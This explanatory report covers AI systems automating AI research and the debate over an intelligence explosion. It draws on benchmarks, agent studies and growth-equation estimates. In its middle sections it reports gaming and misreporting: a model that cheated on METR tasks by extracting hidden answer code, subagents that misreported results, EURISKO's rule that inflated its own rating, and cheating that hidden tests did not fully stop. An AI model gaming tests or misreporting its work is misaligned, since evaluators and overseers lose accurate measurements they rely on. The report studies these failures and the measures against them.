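# AI that speeds up research, and how it could bring rapid or sudden change

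## Background: automated research and the idea of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for most of its history it was speculation, because people did nearly all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies. They also do or help with major parts of the remaining work. Researchers disagree about whether this will lead to an explosion or only to somewhat faster progress. The outcome depends largely on how developers make AI systems, and on which parts of that work a better AI system could speed up.

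### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them example by example to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want.

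The work starts well before that program runs at full size. Someone has an idea, for example that a different mix of data would make the model better at mathematics. They write code to test it, collect a dataset, train one small model with the change and another without it, and compare the two. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into four activities: coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (which includes writing and debugging the code), running them, and analysing the results. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a big one spreads over many machines, and someone has to watch it for signs of failure.

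Ideas that survive go into the large training run, which developers call pre-training. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the network is trained on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then adapt it for particular uses through further training, called post-training, in which they show it examples of good work, or reward it for desirable outputs and penalise it for bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so a human doesn't have to. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of labour, although artificially generated data is now reducing that.

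After that, developers add software that lets the model browse the web, run code or keep notes, and they deploy the result. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Deployment can mean releasing the system to customers or giving it to the company's own staff. Internal deployment makes a loop possible, because staff then use the new system to build the next one.

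The four research activities occur at every stage. For example, researchers run experiments on pre-training data, on rewards and on the surrounding software. The large training run is different because it consists mostly of machines carrying out a plan that people have already settled. A better AI system can take over planning and monitoring the run, but it can shorten the run only by finding a more efficient way to train.

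The word "research" also has a narrower meaning. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, separates engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). AI R&D covers both, so a statement that AI "does most of the work" may be true of engineering but not of research in this narrower sense.

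### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The British statistician I. J. Good gave talks on machine intelligence in 1962 and 1963 and published his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

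Good attached a condition to that last claim, and later writers often omit the condition when they quote him. The blog flyingpenguin, in *Good 1964*, reproduces the fuller passage, in which the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good still favored building such a machine, and wrote in his opening line that human survival depends on building it early.

As Good wrote it, the argument covers a single step, in which people build a machine and the machine builds a better one. An explosion also requires the better machine and its successors to keep building better machines. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes this implicit premise explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

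Repeated improvement does not guarantee an explosion, because the gains could shrink each time. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the crucial assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation improves on its maker by 10 per cent, capability doubles about every seven generations and grows more than a hundredfold after fifty. But if the gains run 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and keep halving, as in an example Chalmers gives, there is an endless succession of better machines but no explosion, because capability levels off at about 21 per cent above where it started.

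Good's reasoning does not rule out the shrinking gains, so "unquestionably" was too strong. Chalmers says the thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not much better designers. He also notes that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. That prediction was wrong, but Good's argument did not depend on it.

Chalmers also argued in 2010 that the loop could run on a capacity other than general intelligence. The capacity must amplify itself, so that a system with more of it can build systems with more still, and it must be linked to the abilities people care about. Programming ability is one of his candidates. In principle, the loop could even begin with a system well below human level overall, provided it had enough of that capacity.

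### PASTA: research as the capability that matters

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes what he calls PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". The term covers AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA may be one system or a collection.

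He chose research because he thinks the scarcity of human minds is the bottleneck on innovation. Computers already help, but they cannot do everything needed to come up with new ideas and make better copies of themselves. People have to do the rest, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI systems could do all of it, this limit would disappear. More ideas would lead to more and better AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

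None of this requires a machine that resembles a person. Karnofsky imagines one system that writes papers, another that checks them for errors, others that draft or criticise designs, and "manager" systems that assign the work. Together, these systems could transform the world even if they were very bad at comforting a friend or running a restaurant. This is why he wanted to drop the "baggage" of the debate over artificial general intelligence, a term that leads people to argue about whether a machine can match people at everything.

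The definition does not settle how large the speed-up would be. Scientists have been handing calculation, simulation and much else to machines for decades, and growth has not exploded. They might go from automating 90 per cent of the work to 99 per cent over many years, at a familiar pace. To answer this, Karnofsky would have to argue that the work still left to humans has held the pace down all along. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how research works and does not follow from the definition.

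### The terms, and why software differs from chips

PASTA covers all of science, while *AI R&D automation* covers only the research that produces AI. It is also a looser term, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues use for any degree of automation, from an AI system that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every step.

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. Ord deliberately defines it broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly die away. Anthropic uses the term for something much more demanding, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that this had not yet happened. People who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement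 has begun. The inclusive definition is more useful because it leaves open how fast the improvement will be.

An *intelligence explosion* is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement could lead to one, or it could just keep progress going at its present rate.

AI systems can contribute to such an acceleration by improving software or chips, but software improvements take effect much sooner. Software here means algorithms, data, code and the way developers organise the work. Once a developer has a better AI system, its researchers can start using it almost at once. Manufacturing chips to a better design and installing them in a data centre usually takes years. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore focus on a *software-driven intelligence explosion*, which comes from software advances alone.

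Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the *generation time*. It matters because gains compound with each turn. Suppose one turn of the software loop takes three months and improves AI systems by 10 per cent. In the three years a chip loop takes to complete one turn, the software loop completes twelve, and the systems become more than three times as good. Software can also be slow to improve, since a new frontier training run can take three months or more, although developers can also keep improving an existing model through post-training.

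Some early versions of the argument mostly left out such delays. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' own working time. Once AI systems are the designers, each doubling makes them think twice as fast, so the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. But a chip factory does not run faster because the designers think faster, and Yudkowsky's essay is now labelled "obsolete". Chalmers calls this series of ever-faster doublings a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's idea, since machines could in principle get faster without getting cleverer, or the reverse.

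### Fast, accelerating and discontinuous change

People who debate an intelligence explosion often confuse three patterns of change. A score for AI capability, measured once a year, can illustrate them.

If yearly readings are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, change is *fast*. The readings grow tenfold every year, so anyone who has seen the first three can predict the fourth.

If the readings are 1, 2, 8, 64, change is *accelerating*, because the score doubles, then grows fourfold, then eightfold. It is still far behind the tenfold series, and an observer might well dismiss it. If both patterns continue, it remains behind in the fifth year, at about 33,000 against 100,000. In the sixth year it reaches about 2.1 million and passes the tenfold series, which is at 1 million.

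If the yearly scores are 1, 2, 4, 8, 200, 400, change is *discontinuous*, meaning that it breaks with the earlier trend. The score had been doubling every year and would have reached 16 next. Instead it rose to 200, which is more than four years of progress at the old rate in a single year. It then went back to doubling, so a discontinuity need not involve any lasting acceleration.

Someone who saw only the first and last years of the accelerating series, 2 and 2.1 million, might mistake it for a jump, though every step followed the same rule. The pattern also depends on the measure. Chalmers observes that for any measure of intelligence on which the explosion argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Counting the zeros in the tenfold series gives 0, 1, 2, 3, which rises by the same amount each step. Counted in doublings, the accelerating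 series goes 0, 1, 3, 6, so it still speeds up.

At least one real measure has accelerated. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete on their own, measured by the time a person would need, used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Yearly growth has therefore risen from about 3.3-fold to about eightfold. This does not show that AI caused the acceleration, since developers were also spending more on chips and staff. It also does not settle whether there will be a discontinuity, which is part of a long dispute between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

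Several obstacles could keep the loop in AI research from accelerating. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, experiments use scarce computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training runs can take a long time. Economists can use growth equations to weigh some of these obstacles against a growing AI workforce, but whether the loop can accelerate depends on quantities that researchers have only begun to measure.

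Acceleration after a slow start is arithmetically possible, as in the series that began 1, 2, 8. It is an empirical question whether AI research follows this pattern, with years of modest gains before a final phase in which AI does most or all of the work.

Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that governments would have to prepare for an intelligence explosion in advance, because it might leave them months to respond and legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish.

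## Which research tasks AI systems can do now

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, search the web and keep working without a person prompting each step. In 2026, agents can do nearly all the engineering in an AI research project. They are much less reliable at deciding what the results mean or what to do when an idea fails.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on almost the whole research cycle in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers by other researchers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table has shifted away from what a model expects. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six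 days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for renting graphics processors (GPUs). Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the table paper a 1, both clear rejections.

### Choosing a problem and proposing ideas

People chose the questions in that test, as they do in most tests of AI research, so there is little evidence on whether an AI system can pick a problem worth months of work. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the public evidence in *Automating AI Research*. He concludes that AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but he doubts that it needs to. He says AI research rarely depends on a breakthrough such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and that researchers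 mostly make a working system bigger, see what breaks and fix it.

Agents do better once they have a question. Both graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. AI systems can also help choose among ideas. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations these systems are better than human experts at predicting which ideas will work.

The agents began to struggle when their first ideas failed. The agent working on tables rejected all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The persona agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours, when the first had given some encouraging results. David Africa, who graded its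 paper, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

### Writing code

AI systems are strongest at coding. SWE-bench, a widely used test, measures how well they fix problems that users have reported in public software projects. According to Clark, the best score rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

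The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also completed all the engineering their projects required. Only one bug needed a human to fix it, and it was in the software that ran the agents. Of the eleven co-authors who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Some debugging is still too hard for AI systems. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve, although Chan and colleagues note that the researchers need hours or days. Research bugs can be hard to find because the program may run without an error message but give a worse result than it should, so someone has to suspect a problem before they can look for it.

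### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how much work AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 50% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. It usually completes the short tasks and fails more of the long ones, so METR fits a curve of success rate against human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

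A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human specialists, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The specialists are new to each task, so someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

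From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days, the seven-month pace that Anthropic cites. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. The exact pace depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older set gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, or about tenfold growth a year, but growth had sped up on both sets.

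METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that a system completes four times out of five. This horizon matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data as of October 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
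| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The intervals are wide because METR has too few long tasks. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to half, it needs tasks that the agent often fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more, so METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Long tasks are also slow and expensive to time. METR had human times for just five of the 31 and used estimates for the others. With so little data on long tasks, the results depend more on how the data are analysed. When METR (2026)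 corrected a modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent.

Cheating makes the figures even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR estimates the model's horizon at about 11 hours if it counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

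### Running experiments

AI agents can now run experiments largely by themselves. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents used hundreds of GPU hours without serious trouble. When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent found that a system directory was missing and fixed the problem.

They were worse at planning their time and money. Both agents spent less than half of the $3,000, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper. When the researchers repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly.

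Agents do much better when the aim is to improve a number. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues published in 2026, tests work closer to that of an AI company. An agent receives a small base model and a benchmark, and has a fixed time to raise the model's score through post-training. The test uses four base models and seven benchmarks, which include mathematics, science, programming and health questions. According to Clark, the best agents had a weighted average of 25 to 28 per cent in April 2026. The developers' own post-trained versions of the models scored 51 per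 cent, though those teams presumably had far more time. By July, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train one of the company's smaller models.

In at least one case, agents have beaten human researchers on a research problem. Wen and colleagues built the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, released in April 2026, to study how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A human researcher suggests a direction, and a team of agents invents training methods, tests them and measures how well the stronger model performs. Some of the agents' methods beat the one Anthropic's researchers designed. Clark cautions that the experiment was small and that the methods do not yet work on a production model.

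### Judging results

The agents in the open-ended study often drew large conclusions from weak evidence. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and gave up any idea that failed there. Viet Nguyen, who graded the table paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. Because each agent started with its most ambitious idea, giving up ideas this way left it with the weakest one.

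Each agent could send its draft to a second AI agent that acted as a referee, and in fifteen rounds of review the referee never accepted a paper. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but it listed the fatal ones alongside many minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues point out that it remains uncertain how good the referee's judgement is, because both papers were bad and a referee that rejected everything would have done just as well.

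The researchers found no sign that the agents had invented or hidden results to make their papers look better. Subagents (helpers that the main agent started) misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same weaknesses, so the weaknesses are unlikely to be specific to one model. Newer models may do better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after the study, and the researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

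### Writing up

The writing was surprisingly weak for systems built on language models. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been sufficient grounds for rejection without review. The persona paper had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the human version, and cited 16 works, compared with 52. The graders found the prose dense and so full of hedges that they struggled to tell what the agent had done.

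An AI-written paper has passed peer review for a workshop. The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, proposes an idea, writes and runs the experiments, and writes the whole paper. Its developers sent three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, where the reviewers did not know who had written the papers. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do beforehand. Lu and colleagues described this work in *Nature* in March 2026.

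That result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Workshops at machine-learning conferences can have laxer standards than the main programme, as Chan and colleagues note. Even main-conference review is unreliable. NeurIPS, where the humans in the open-ended study had submitted their papers, has run two experiments in which separate committees reviewed the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. The AI Scientist showed that a system can go through the whole research cycle and sometimes produce an acceptable short paper, but one success in three attempts is little evidence of how often it would produce good research.

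### Why automatic checking comes first

AI systems do best at the parts of research where a computer can quickly check the result, partly because they can try many ideas that fail. Suppose one change in fifty makes a training program faster. An agent that can test a change in five minutes will find a good one about every four hours. If an expert needs a day to judge each change, the same search takes about fifty working days.

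Automatic checks also help in post-training, because a program can grade a huge number of a model's attempts. People can't grade research papers in such numbers, but a reliable AI reviewer could. It therefore matters whether the referee in the open-ended study could tell good work from bad.

Automatic scores can also make a system look better than it is. METR found that agents score substantially lower when it judges their work as a whole than when it uses an automatic test. Metavert cites a May 2026 report in which METR judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

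This problem dates back to the early self-improving programs. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language history of the subject, describes EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in 1981 to write and revise its own problem-solving rules. One rule got a nearly perfect usefulness rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something.

No one knows how much of AI development is work that a computer can check. If Clark is right that most progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks, agents could contribute a great deal without good research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the open-ended skills they tested may not be essential for speeding up AI progress.

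### Improving, and getting better at improving

A research agent is software that people can score, so another agent can try to improve it. The company Weco AI published an experiment of this kind, called AIDE², in July 2026. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on machine-learning tasks by writing code, running it and trying to raise the score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's tools and instructions, tests the new version and keeps it if it scores better.

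Weco let the system run unattended for eight days. It took about 100 outer steps, according to AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026), and Huxiu reports that these produced seven successive improvements. More than nine in ten steps therefore produced no improvement, and the tests filtered them out. The final agent beat one that human experts had tuned by hand for two years. It also did better on tasks not used in the process, which suggests that it had not merely learned to pass particular tests. Hidden tests reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

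Weco calls this "Level-1" recursive self-improvement, which is fair in the broad sense that one AI system built a better one. But the experiment did not show that the improved agent was better at improving agents, which it would need to be for the gains to compound. Weco could test this by running the original agent and the final agent in turn in the outer loop, with the same starting program and budget, and comparing how much each improves the program. Both should start from the same program because later improvements are usually harder to find, so a better improver that started from a more advanced program might appear to have made no progress.

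On OpenAI's internal "RSI Index" (for recursive self-improvement), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent and its predecessor scored 41.7. According to Huxiu, the index measures how well a model does AI research work, such as fixing research systems and running experiments. It does not measure whether each generation of models is better than the last at producing the next.

Huxiu does not find enough public evidence that any system has crossed this line. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) are slightly more positive in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They find that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings, and that no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

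A fixed test also limits how far such a loop can go, because an agent that has mastered the test has nothing left to improve on. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system in which the agent and its evaluator develop together, so the test gets harder as the agent gets better. Huxiu recommends keeping the evaluator outside the improving system's control, since the system could otherwise raise its score by corrupting the evaluator, much as EURISKO's rule did.

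## How AI that improves AI could make progress accelerate

Chan and colleagues estimate how large a research workforce a single developer could run once AI systems match top human experts at all of AI research. The estimate takes little more than dividing one number by another, but it is much harder to tell whether such a workforce could more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

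### How large the automated workforce would be

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce by dividing the number of tokens a developer can generate in a day by the number needed to do one researcher's daily work.

By one estimate, OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ (half a million) tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If a researcher-day takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million, researchers. The tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers.

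OpenAI would have to stop serving its customers to use all that computing power for research. The estimate also assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems, and the first ones may need far more. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give the example of a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Even 10 million copies of it would do only the work of a few thousand people.

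But running costs fall quickly. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of getting a given level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task, and that better software accounts for a substantial part of the drop. They calculate that at the current pace of efficiency improvements, an automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

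Twenty million researchers would not make research thousands of times faster, since many would duplicate each other's work or wait for experiments to finish. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling roughly every six months in early 2025. Their rough guess is that full automation would shorten this to a month or two. This large jump could happen only once. Progress would keep accelerating only if the workforce kept growing faster than the research got harder.

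### Fizzle or explosion

Eth and Davidson show the difference with a toy example. A developer has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers, who write two papers a month. The next doubling takes more papers than the first, and whether progress accelerates depends on how many more.

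| Outcome | Papers for each doubling | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Steady growth | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, even the last, so each doubling takes more work than the one before. The workforce also doubles each time, so progress keeps a steady pace if the work doubles too. If the work triples, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. If the work grows by only 50%, each doubling takes 25% less time than the one before, and the endless series of doublings fits into eight months.

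### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain innovation in the economy as a whole. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI, and so do Chan and colleagues, who write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is software quality, or how much capability AI software gets from a given amount of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, *A* rose 700-fold. The left side of the equation, *dA/dt*, is how fast *A* is rising at a given moment.

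*E* is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how good and how fast they are.

*λ* (lambda) measures how much research output rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is 0.5, they produce only about 41 per cent more, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

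*β* (beta) is how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect. It is easiest to see after dividing both sides of the equation by *A*, which turns the speed into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, doubling software quality halves the growth rate, unless research output doubles as well. With human researchers, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation it grows with the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so *E* equals *A* times some constant *k*. Putting *kA* in place of *E* gives:

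growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as *A* rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. If they are equal, the growth rate stays the same. Chan and colleagues call λ divided by β the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Ord's equivalent condition is that the exponent 1+λ−β must be above 1.

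In the toy example, λ is 1 because two researchers write exactly twice as many papers as one. The three rows of the table then have r values of about 0.6, exactly 1 and about 1.7.

Software could still improve a lot if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson work out a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year. They think this might be close to the current yearly improvement in frontier systems, which also benefit from more and better chips. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

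### The same dispute in an older form

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument, without numbers, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). Once the system does the improving, that effort grows with its intelligence.

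In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) objected that recalcitrance may grow too. If it stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if it rises in line with intelligence, intelligence eventually rises by about the same amount each year, because the two effects cancel out. Recalcitrance might rise for the same reason that underlies β, which is that a system would make the easiest improvements first. Benthall accepted that this was "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

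Both cases fit the growth equation. With λ at 1, constant recalcitrance gives a β of 1 and an r of 1, while Benthall's rising recalcitrance gives a β of 2 and an r of 0.5. So constant recalcitrance, which Benthall took to be explosive, produces only steady exponential growth, and growth accelerates only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. The disagreement was about the size of a number that nobody had yet tried to measure for AI.

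Benthall also argued that some kinds of self-improvement must reach a limit. No calculation can be more than perfectly accurate, or run faster than the hardware allows. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 for reasons like these, but that leaves open how much progress comes first. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above human level, since humans are probably just the first species clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible.

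### How fast the acceleration could be

In one numerical example, Chan and colleagues average estimates of λ and β from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference between them is 0.39, and r is about 1.39.

Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent (1 ÷ 1.31) as long as the one before. The first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computing power needed for training. The next doublings take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on, and the ninth takes about two weeks.

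Progress is ten times faster than at the start after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the series:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then the software is about 500 times better than at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The example starts at full automation with progress still at today's pace, so it leaves out the initial jump that millions of additional researchers would bring. If that jump cut the first doubling to one month, the nine doublings would take less than four months. On the other hand, 4.5 months may be too short for the first doubling. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 works out to one doubling about every nine months, and at that starting pace the nine doublings would take almost three years.

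The example also can't continue for long. If the doublings kept shortening at the same rate, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold mark. Chan and colleagues say this is impossible, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. For simplicity, they also assume that experiment compute, data and the length of training runs don't slow the research.

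### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research. When software improves at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements. r is then the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

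The best-known study of growing difficulty, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that fields including computer chips, agriculture and drug development needed more and more research to keep progressing at the same rate. This means that β was well above zero in these fields.

This does not mean that r is below 1. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of total research spending on computer hardware has halved the cost of computing power about seven times. For graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, it was about five times. They warn that both figures may be too high. The figures also don't exactly match r in the growth equation, because spending pays for equipment as well as people. Still, chips improved very quickly even as new ideas for improving them became harder to find. There was no explosion because better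 chips did only a small part of the work of designing the next ones.

For software, Forethought lists central estimates from the research group Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. Image recognition is the closest of these to today's AI, and its value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stays fixed.

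The λ and β in the 17-month example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in each area as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

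Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their analysis is rough. A count of language papers misses research in other areas that language models depend on. For instance, the transformer uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to work in computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress for each area, so they had to assume it was constant, although reasoning models may have raised it.

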